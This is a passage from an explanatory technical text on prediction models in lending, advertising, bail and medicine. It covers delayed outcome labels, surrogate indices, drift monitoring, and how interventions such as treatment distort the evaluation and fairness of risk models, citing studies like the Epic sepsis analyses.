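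The case for deliberate randomisation is therefore much weaker for bail than for loans. Jailing someone whom a judge would have released, merely to complete a data set, seems indefensible, and it wouldn't reveal the missing outcome. Releasing a few people whom a judge would narrowly have jailed is easier to defend, especially if the charges are minor. Courts can also learn a good deal without adding any randomisation, because they already assign cases to lenient and strict judges almost at random. Similar defendants go free or stay in jail depending on which judge they get, and using the records of these cases to improve decisions exposes nobody to additional risk.

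Refusing to explore, by never accepting applicants whom the model would reject, harms people too, but they are harder to identify. Each month the lender wrongly refuses some applicants with no credit history. They never learn that they would have been good customers, and they have no repayment record to support a complaint. For small loans, an organisation that refuses 400 people a month based on an untested estimate has little basis for calling it reckless to accept 20 of them.

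## Delayed ground truth: deciding before outcomes are known

The invented lender can learn the outcomes of people it accepts by waiting, which it can't do for people it refuses. Label delay is the time between a decision and when its outcome is known. During this delay, the lender can't tell whether a borrower with no recorded default will default later.

The two outcomes also become known at different times. A lender learns of a month-3 default in month 3, but can't be sure that a borrower has repaid without defaulting until the 24 months are over. Similarly, a fraud report or an online purchase can come on any day of the waiting period, so its absence is certain only at the end.

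### How long outcomes take

Some of the shortest delays are in advertising. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes Twitter users clicking on an ad a minute, an hour or even a day after it appeared. Purchases take longer, up to a month according to Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). According to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), customers report unauthorised card charges days or weeks after the transaction, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. Medical outcomes may take months or years.

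Credit scoring often tracks outcomes for 24 months, as FICO does, and recidivism research often uses the same period. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do et al., 2026) uses it for the COMPAS data, a widely studied set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. The paper also gives the example of a hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days. The length of the delay is partly a choice, and a 30-day window gives the hospital labels quickly but misses readmissions in the third month.

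Organisations add their own delays, such as the time banks take to validate a new model before using it. Solozobov estimates that it can take six months or more after the first sign of a problem for outcomes to confirm it.

### One year of defaults out of two

Of the 600 loans the lender makes in one month, 30 default within 24 months, but only 12 of those default in the first year. An analyst who looks at the loans after a year and counts the other 588 as repaid will get a default rate of 2% instead of 5%. Leaving out every loan whose outcome is still open is even worse, because only the 12 defaults remain and the default rate would be 100%.

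A better method uses the relation

early rate = final rate × share of eventual defaults visible so far.

If 40% of defaults on older loans normally happened in the first year, a lender that sees 2% of new loans default in their first year can divide 2% by 0.4 to get the correct eventual default rate of 5%. *TWICE* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) uses the same relation for purchases that follow a click on an ad.

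The correction fails if the timing of defaults changes. Suppose a downturn causes the same 30 borrowers to default sooner, so that 60% of the defaults, or 18, come in the first year. The early rate is now 3%, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of 7.5%, although the total number of defaults is the same.

| What happened | Defaults in year 1 | Defaults in year 2 | True rate | Estimate after one year |
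|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 12 | 18 | 5% | 5% |
| Same defaults, sooner | 18 | 12 | 5% | 7.5% |
| More defaults, usual timing | 18 | 27 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

After one year, the last two rows look identical. As Li and colleagues point out for advertising, early labels alone cannot distinguish a change in the number of eventual outcomes from a change in how quickly they occur. The lender would find out which change had happened during the second year, when it saw either about 12 more defaults or about 27.

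The timing of defaults can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups both default at a rate of 5%, but 60% of the defaults in one group come in the first year and only 20% in the other. Their first-year default rates are 3% and 1%. If the lender assumes that 40% of defaults come in the first year and divides both rates by 0.4, it gets 7.5% and 2.5%, so the first group appears three times as risky as the second even though they are equally risky. This is differential error in the label, and it disappears only when the second year's outcomes come in or the lender estimates the timing separately for each group.

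Waiting for complete outcomes delays the lender's response to change. Suppose the default rate rises to 9% for all loans made from January onwards. By the time the first of those loans are 24 months old, the lender has made 24 × 600 = 14,400 loans. With a profit of £80 on each repaid loan and a loss of £920 on each default, these loans lose £144,000 in total instead of earning £432,000. The lender may then tighten its rules just as conditions improve, because delay can make a system that retrains on its own results swing back and forth.

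### Waiting for outcomes to mature

Many lenders train only on loans whose outcome period is over. The labels are then as complete as they will ever be, and lenders don't have to model the timing of defaults. But if the outcome period is two years, the model learns only from people who borrowed at least two years ago. This is a serious problem only if the relationship between features and default has changed since then.

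In advertising, models can become outdated quickly because new campaigns start every hour. Ktena and colleagues report that in Twitter's internal tests, even a five-minute delay in updating a model could seriously hurt its performance. Waiting less time for a click before labeling an ad keeps the model more current, but it also mislabels more late clicks as refusals, which they call "fake negatives". They found no obvious ideal length for the wait.

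### Modelling whether and when

Chapelle's 2014 paper proposed using recent cases without treating their outcomes as final. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) traces the applied research on delayed feedback to that paper. The method fits two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a person who clicks on an ad will ever buy, and the other estimates how long after the click buyers take to buy.

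As Ktena and colleagues explain, Chapelle assumed that the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so a buyer who hasn't bought yet is equally likely to do so in any coming hour. Both p and λ depend on the features. The probability of seeing no purchase by time e after the click is

(1 − p) + p × exp(−λe).

The part in brackets is the chance that a purchase will never come, and the rest is the chance that it will come but hasn't yet. For a purchase that came after a delay of d, the corresponding term is p × λ × exp(−λd). Training fits p and λ to make the recorded purchases and non-purchases most likely. The advertiser then keeps the model of p and discards the model of the delay.

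The method gives more weight to a missing purchase as time passes since the click. If 5% of people who click eventually buy, after an average of five days, someone who hasn't bought after one day still has a 4.1% chance of buying. After 20 days the chance is about 0.1%, and the method treats that person as almost certain never to buy.

By the same reasoning, a borrower who has not defaulted after a year has on average a 3.1% chance of defaulting later, down from the original 5%, because 18 of the 588 remaining borrowers will default. Gaikwad uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much information the absence of an outcome provides. By that measure, a year of waiting removes about 32% of the lender's uncertainty about who will default, although only 2% of the loans have confirmed outcomes. Gaikwad has not proved that a learner can use all of this information when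 one outcome is much rarer than the other, as it is here. The calculation also assumes that the lender already knows the usual timing of defaults.

The exponential distribution fits some delays better than others. It puts the highest rate of defaults on the day of the loan, but a borrower can't default before the first instalment is due. Later methods estimate the shape of the delay distribution from the data. But any joint model has to estimate long delays from old cases, so a downturn that speeds up defaults will bias its estimates, much as it biased those from the simple division by 0.4.

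### Correcting a model that never stops training

Chapelle's method requires an organisation to store unresolved cases and recheck them as they age, which is difficult for a company that shows millions of ads. Twitter's system instead gave the model every ad immediately, labelled "not clicked". If the user clicked later, the system gave the model the same ad again, labelled "clicked".

Suppose that users eventually click on 50 of 1,000 ads. The model trains on 1,000 negative examples and 50 positive ones, so it learns a rate of 50/1,050, or 4.8%. In general, if the true probability is p, the model learns b = p/(1 + p), and the company can recover p by calculating b/(1 − b). The error is small for rare events, but the model would estimate a true rate of 50% as 33%.

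Ktena and colleagues compared five training methods, including Chapelle's and two that correct for the extra negatives. In live tests, their best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than training with no correction. Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data, but all three methods they introduced to this problem beat it with a larger neural network on Twitter's own data.

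*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) proposes another approach, which gives the recorded cases different weights. In the lender's data after one year, each of the 12 visible defaults would count 2.5 times, to represent the 30 that will eventually occur. Each of the 588 other loans would count 0.97 times, to represent the 570 that will be repaid. The weights depend on the same estimate of timing.

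Li and colleagues try to keep that estimate up to date by learning from late purchases as they arrive. This is hard because the purchases that arrive today come from clicks of many different ages. Suppose half of all loan defaults happen after 6 months and half after 18 months, and a lender doubled its lending from 600 to 1,200 loans a month a year ago. This month it will see 30 defaults on 6-month-old loans and 15 on 18-month-old loans. Two thirds of defaults will seem to happen at 6 months, instead of half, because there are more new loans.

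Their method adjusts for this by keeping a running total of the purchases the model predicted for each past period's clicks. In a live test in the video app Kwai's advertising system, it raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions, including purchases, by 2.1%, and the company then adopted it for all traffic. The method still assumes that delays stay stable within each group of similar clicks, and Li and colleagues don't claim that its delay estimates are unbiased.

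### Learning rules that tolerate delay

Some systems learn by trial and error, repeatedly choosing among several options and updating their estimates as outcomes arrive. Researchers measure such a system by its regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had always chosen the best option. Gaikwad cites a result by Joulani and colleagues that delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret if the environment isn't changing. After an initial period without feedback, the system learns about as fast as it would have without the delay. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) extended these methods to online sales, including cases in which the system never records a sale that comes too late.

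In October 2026, Kher and colleagues published an experiment on how much delay a learner can tolerate. In each run of 50,000 cases, the learner chose one classifier per case from a set and saw only that classifier's prediction. The sets included trained models, language models and groups of human annotators. The learner used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible accuracy for each classifier given the results so far and picks the classifier with the highest draw. This means it sometimes chooses classifiers whose accuracy is still uncertain.

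Correct answers arrived after random delays averaging 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, and any due after the run ended never arrived. Delays averaging up to 1,000 rounds increased regret on accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points per case. Delay had no effect when the learner optimized only for fairness, because the fairness measure compared how often each group got a positive prediction, which doesn't require outcomes. Thompson sampling was less dominant when delays were long. When the classifiers were language models judging whether comments were toxic, a rule that always chose the option with the best record so far usually did better than Thompson sampling once delays averaged 100 rounds or more.

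This is encouraging for an online platform, but much less so for a lender. A delay of 1,000 rounds is 2% of a 50,000-round run. The lender would have to learn for 100 years before a 24-month delay was as small a share. The researchers also drew every case from the same fixed population, whereas the lender's applicants and the economy would change many times in a century. In the experiment, the correct answer could arrive whatever the classifier had predicted, while a lender gets no outcome for someone it refuses.

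Delays may also be longest for the people about whom the learner has the least data. Kher and colleagues expect that their mathematical guarantee would then depend on the group whose share of all cases, multiplied by the share of its labels that arrive in reasonable time, is smallest.

### Early signals as new proxy labels

An organisation that can't wait for an outcome may instead use something it can observe sooner, which statisticians call a surrogate. The lender might use a missed payment in the first three months in place of default within 24 months. The missed payment is then a proxy for default, which was already a proxy label for hardship.

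A single surrogate can miss much of a treatment's long-term effect, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several. An organisation first uses old records that contain both early and late outcomes to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and people's background features. It then runs a short experiment, measures the early outcomes, and uses the model to predict each person's late outcome. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

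The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once the early outcomes and background features are known, knowing whether a person received the treatment doesn't help predict the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two more assumptions. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the old records as in the experiment.

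Suppose the lender tests text-message reminders on 1,000 borrowers. In its old records, 10% of borrowers missed an early payment, and 32% of those later defaulted, compared with 2% of the rest. That makes 50 defaults per 1,000 borrowers. With reminders, only 5% miss an early payment, so the index predicts 16 + 19 = 35 defaults. But if the reminders only helped forgetful people who were never going to default, there will still be 50 defaults, even though missed payments predicted default well in the old data.

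A change can even improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome it stands in for. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a news feed with fewer checks on content quality. The change that mattered most was switching off the protections against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. A company that judged the change after one month would have wrongly concluded that removing the protections was good for its business.

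Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In the paper, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. This comparison does not show whether the decisions would still match after two years, however, and the experts acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce because companies rarely run long experiments.

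Evidence from *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also suggests that combining early signals can help. After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index of these signals were indistinguishable from those estimated with revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. This shows that an index can work in one business, but the company had to wait 18 months to confirm it.

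A surrogate can also stop working because people optimize for it. One expert gave the example of a platform that finds that users active on day 7 tend to stay, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer indicates that someone likes the product. For this reason, among others, Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check a surrogate, even if a company can't run many.

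### Monitoring during the blind period

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". Organisations still monitor their models during this time using what they can observe, such as input drift (a change in the kinds of people or transactions that arrive) and score drift (a change in the model's predictions about them).

A common measure of both is the population stability index. An analyst divides a variable into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

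(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Financial firms typically treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift. If the share of the lender's applicants without a steady job rose from 40% to 60%, the index would be 0.16, so even this large change would not trigger an alarm. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Solozobov notes that it has no known error rate. An alarm also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a model may predict well for a new mix of applicants.

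The more serious weakness is that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose 100 of the 600 people who borrow from the lender each month live in a town with one large factory, and 5 of those 100 normally default. The factory then closes a few months after one group has borrowed, and 20 of the 100 default, raising total defaults among the 600 from 30 to 45. When they applied, these people had the same jobs, incomes and credit histories as earlier borrowers, so the model gave them the same scores. Neither the inputs nor the scores had drifted, so monitoring them could not reveal the problem.

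The model's own confidence scores don't solve this. Some software estimates a model's current accuracy from its predicted probabilities, assuming they are still correct on average. The lender's model would still predict 30 defaults, so the software would report no problem.

Solozobov tested these limits on 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A simple model trained on the first 30 days scored the transactions in five later 30-day periods. Solozobov then altered the later data in three ways and used an automatic monitor to look for the damage by tracking input drift, score drift and the model's uncertainty.

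| Change to the later data | Periods in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to three inputs, and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% in the first period to 0.2% in the fifth, while the monitor's signals were identical to those it gave with no change. This result was certain in advance, because only the labels changed and the monitor did not use them. It is still a useful warning about fraud, where criminals deliberately try to make their transactions look like everyone else's. The perfect scores in the other two cases are less impressive than they look, because the test compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same transactions, which no real bank has.

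Signals that depend on events after the decision can do better. Complaints, requests for more time to pay and early defaults may rise before final outcomes are known. Solozobov warns that complaints and similar signals can also change because of new policies or staffing, and that estimates from early outcomes assume that the usual timing still holds.

In the factory example, the lender would see 18 defaults in the first year instead of 12, the same as in the downturn that only sped up defaults. Location would help distinguish the two cases, because eight of the defaults would be in the factory town, which normally has only five over the full two years. Faster timing alone probably wouldn't explain that. But the lender would have to think of dividing the loans by town, and with numbers this small, it could easily find patterns that were only chance.

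Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes regularly rather than relying on the monitor alone. If an organisation can pay to learn some outcomes early, it should choose at least some of those cases at random. A bank could phone 500 randomly chosen cardholders each week and ask whether they recognise their latest transactions. The calls would also reveal fraud that customers hadn't noticed. The lender can't make a default happen sooner, but it could extend its telephone survey about hardship to recent borrowers and use their answers as another surrogate.

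## When the decision changes the outcome it predicted

Even outcomes that arrive on time can mislead a lender if its own decisions helped cause them. Suppose 6% of a group of applicants would default on ordinary terms, but 9% would default at a higher interest rate because the instalments are harder to pay. An old model rated this group as risky, so the lender charged them the higher interest rate and recorded a 9% default rate. A new model trained on those records will place the group above the lender's 8% threshold for refusal, and the lender will turn away people who would have been profitable on ordinary terms.

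An intervention effect is a change in the outcome caused by the decision itself. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two situations in which it matters. In "selective opportunity", an organisation grants something such as a loan or bail, and needs to know what would happen if a person received it. In "selective intervention", it offers help such as tutoring or medical care, and needs to know what would happen to a person without it. The organisation can't learn either directly from past records, because they mix people who received different decisions.

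### Three questions a score might answer

Suppose a hospital sends nurses to visit some patients at home after discharge, to prevent emergency readmissions. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without visits and Y(1) the outcome with them, where 1 means readmission. A score could estimate any of three quantities:

- Risk under current practice, P(Y = 1 | X): how often patients like this return, given the care that doctors now choose for them.
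- Untreated risk, P(Y(0) = 1 | X): how often they would return if nobody visited them.
- Benefit, P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X): how much the visits would reduce that risk.

The table gives all three for three invented types of patient.

| Patient | Share now visited | Risk without visits | Risk with visits | Risk under current practice | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 20% | 22% | 20 points |
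| B | 20% | 60% | 55% | 59% | 5 points |
| C | 0% | 30% | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

Ranking the patient types from highest to lowest risk under current practice gives the order B, C, A. Ranking them by untreated risk gives B, A, C, and ranking them by benefit gives C, A, B. Type A patients look the safest in the hospital's records only because nurses already visit most of them.

If the hospital has 100 patients of each type and can visit 200 people, choosing by benefit prevents 45 readmissions. Choosing by current-practice risk prevents 30, and choosing by untreated risk prevents 25, because both give 100 places to type B patients, whom the visits barely help. Liu and colleagues explain that a decision-maker who cares only about improving outcomes should choose by the effect of the intervention. But effects are much harder to estimate than risks, because nobody sees the same person both with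 and without help.

### A correct prediction that looks wrong

Take 1,000 patients of type A. A model correctly estimates their untreated risk at 40%, and doctors respond by arranging visits for all of them. The visits work, so 200 patients return to hospital instead of 400. An auditor who compares the prediction with the recorded outcomes will find that the model predicted twice as many readmissions as occurred. (Retraining on these outcomes would build the auditor's mistake into the next model.)

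The model's ranking can also seem to fail. Analysts usually measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose another 1,000 patients have an untreated risk of 20% and receive no visits. If nobody received visits, the AUC across the two groups would be 0.62. Once visits cut the first group's risk to 20%, the AUC falls to 0.5, even though the model worked as the hospital intended.

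A prediction is self-defeating when people act on it and prevent what it predicted. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn that a hospital might withdraw a beneficial model because its measured accuracy had fallen. But a model that predicts badly will also have a low AUC, so a fall in accuracy isn't evidence of benefit.

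### A harmful prediction that looks right

The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from people they expect to do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a medical centre wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It keeps the therapy for patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

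Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of every 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. If the centre then uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of every 100 such patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71.

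Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, and before the model arrived doctors treated either everybody or nobody. With the model, they treat one group only, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups, there are four possibilities:

| Before the model | Treated with the model | AUC | Patients' outcomes |
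|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Those predicted to do badly | Falls | Improve |
| Nobody treated | Those predicted to do well | Rises | Improve |
| Everybody treated | Those predicted to do badly | Falls | Get worse |
| Everybody treated | Those predicted to do well | Rises | Get worse |

Whether AUC rises or falls after deployment depends on which group gets the treatment, while the effect on patients depends on what doctors did before. So a change in AUC doesn't show whether the model helped patients unless the analyst also knows the earlier treatment policy. A model can be highly accurate on historical data, even from other hospitals, and still harm patients. In the paper's simulations, harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment even when the treatment worked about equally well for everyone.

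Their result on calibration is more surprising. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% go on to have the outcome. In the same setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use cannot have changed anyone's chance of the outcome. Either doctors treated the same people as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong. If a model led doctors to stop giving an ineffective treatment, survival would stay the same, but patients would avoid the side effects.

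Few hospitals treated everybody or nobody before they adopted a model, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases to future work. But some doctors do use predictions in the risky way. The paper cites prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid giving patients with a poor outlook aggressive treatment that they assume would be futile. This harms patients if the treatment would have helped them, and the accuracy of the scores can't show whether it would have.

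### Target specification bias

A model can also learn a dangerous pattern from past treatment before it is deployed. In the mid-1990s, a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana developed models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Its neural network predicted death well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the probable reason was that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that admitted patients by predicted risk would have given low priority to patients with asthma, even though their survival had depended on that care.

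Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define target specification bias, a mismatch between the outcome as decision-makers define it and the outcome as the labels represent it. Careful record-keeping can't remove this bias. The pneumonia records correctly counted deaths under the care each patient actually received, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care.

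Tal separates this problem from the use of a proxy such as medical cost. Cost and illness are different kinds of thing, so a developer can switch to a better label. But a hospital can't record how many patients would have died under care it didn't give. More data from the same hospital would only confirm that patients with asthma rarely die of pneumonia, and a standard fairness check would not reveal the problem.

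Tal models a remedy on metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock's conditions depart from the ideal, correct for the difference, and report the remaining uncertainty. Model builders could similarly state which conditions they want to hold equal and then investigate how actual care differed from them.

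Choosing those conditions takes medical judgement. "The same care" could mean intensive care for everyone or a prescription and bed rest at home. Patients with asthma might be at average risk in intensive care but at very high risk at home. The prediction for home care is more useful when deciding whom to admit. Tal accepts that doctors may need several such predictions, and that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about which ones matter.

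### Estimating the risk without the intervention

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, show how to estimate untreated risk from ordinary records. The basic step is to train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. Its predictions then apply to everyone if three assumptions hold. Consistency means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. The other two, exchangeability and positivity, are the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions used in reweighting a lender's borrowers. If doctors had admitted every pneumonia patient with asthma, for example, positivity would fail because the hospital would have no data on how such patients fare at home.

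Testing the model requires another step, because people who went without help aren't typical. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines the model's predictions with a correction from the observed cases. Suppose a child welfare agency received 100 similar calls about possible abuse and investigated 75 of them. A model predicts that 30% of such families would be the subject of another call if nobody investigated. That would mean 7.5 further calls among the 25 that weren't investigated, but there are 10. Each of the 25 represents four of the original calls, so the excess of 2.5 is multiplied by four, and the estimate for all 100 rises from 30 to 40. If the three assumptions hold, the estimate is correct in large samples when either the risk predictions or the estimated chances of investigation are correct.

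They applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether there would be another call about the same child within six months. They trained a conventional model on all the calls and a counterfactual model only on those the county had not investigated. The conventional model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal when judged only on uninvestigated calls. The doubly robust test favoured the counterfactual model and indicated that the conventional one underestimated risk in families that the county's services had helped.

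Nobody knows the true untreated risks, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. If each model had selected half the calls for investigation, roughly the share the county actually investigated, the conventional model would have caught just over half of the cases in which social workers later placed the child outside the home, and the counterfactual model would have caught 73%. Among investigated cases, the conventional model ranked the risk of placement with an AUC of 0.48, worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactual model.

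This is fairly good evidence that the conventional model was unsafe for screening calls. It is weaker evidence that the counterfactual estimates were right, because social workers can be wrong about which children are in danger. Exchangeability may also fail, since screeners may have acted on unrecorded facts. Coston and colleagues argue that the data contained most of what screeners used, including their own risk ratings, but they acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested.

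Interventions can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a class in which everyone who sees a tutor passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged got help and passed. Similarly, in the county's data, Black families were more likely to receive an intervention that reduced their risk, so a conventional check made the counterfactual model look badly calibrated by race.

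These methods are still hard to test independently. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges that its main tests assumed its own estimates of the treatment's effects were correct. Another test would have avoided this circularity, but it required assumptions that the data did not support.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

The Epic Sepsis Model, which was built to warn doctors of sepsis, missed most cases in outside tests. Its inputs also included antibiotics, and doctors often suspect sepsis and begin treatment before the patient meets the formal criteria. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis could therefore have come from treatment that doctors had already started.

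Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They looked for the first order of antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with progressively earlier predictions.

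| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient chosen at random. Part of the decline came from having less data earlier in the stay. The score of a simpler model that used vital signs and other information, but not doctors' orders, also fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that it relied partly on doctors' suspicions. The study covered one medical centre, and an order for a test is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking.

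Epic's second version seems to have largely fixed this fault. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

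Even this test could have overstated the new model's accuracy, because the hospitals were already acting on its alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help create the label it was scored against. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals adopted the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

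A warning can also come before a patient meets the formal criteria and still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the model

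When Becker's reported the Michigan findings in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients. This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, because no measure of accuracy can show whether patients did better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or other care-givers, chosen at random, have access to the model and the rest don't. If 22% of patients return to hospital when their care-givers have access and 28% when they don't, and the difference is too large to be chance, access to the model helped, even if its AUC fell. A hospital that can't run a trial could compare outcomes before and after it introduced the model, separately for important groups of patients. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing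 or a new drug, could account for any difference.

A trial measures the combined effect of a model's predictions and people's responses to them. According to *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (2024), early-warning tools in hospitals have often failed to improve patients' outcomes. One that succeeded, the Advanced Alert Monitor, combined its predictions with dedicated monitoring teams and a set follow-up procedure. A hospital that bought a similar model without the teams should not expect the same benefit.

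The design of a trial can also change its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates different designs using data from an experiment with judges, and argues that design choices can affect how much judges respond to a score. The estimated effect may then differ from the effect in normal use.

Organisations update their models often and can't run a trial each time. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) proposes using earlier trials to calculate a range for a new model's effect. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect prediction would have in the same case. This is plausible for diagnosis, where a correct answer usually leads to better treatment. It fails in the radiotherapy example, where a patient with a fast-growing tumour would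 have received radiotherapy if the model had wrongly predicted long survival.

### When risk is a fair guide to benefit

An organisation can choose whom to help by predicting risk alone if the intervention reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion, because the people at highest risk then have the most to gain. For example, a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 40% risk by 10 points and an 8% risk by only 2. The prediction has to be of untreated risk, since risk under current practice may be low because people are already getting help.

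Evidence from trials gives the reply some support. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely among people with similar risks.

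Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates of benefit by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. Choosing people by these estimates did substantially better than choosing them by risk, and usually still did better when the estimates were somewhat biased or the policymaker gave extra weight to helping the worst off. But most of the trials had too little data to estimate individual benefits accurately in practice, so an organisation with only a small trial may do better to rank people by risk than by a very noisy estimate of benefit.

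Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to renew financial aid applications, which the City University of New York sent to randomly chosen students from a group of more than 53,000. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Ranking students by risk and reminding only those least likely to apply would have worked very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying, and Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding half the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

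A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.5. A student with a 50% chance of applying then has a 60% chance, a gain of 10 percentage points, while students with a 5% or 95% chance gain only about 2 points. Likewise, if an intervention cuts everyone's odds of a bad outcome by the same factor, the benefit rises with risk until the risk is somewhat above 50%, then falls. Ranking by risk is therefore safer for uncommon events such as loan defaults than for missing the deadline, which 63% of students would have done without a reminder. It is never safe if the intervention can't help the people at highest risk, as with the type B patients. An organisation can find that out only by comparing similar people who did and didn't receive the intervention.

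## Feedback loops when a model is retrained on its own results

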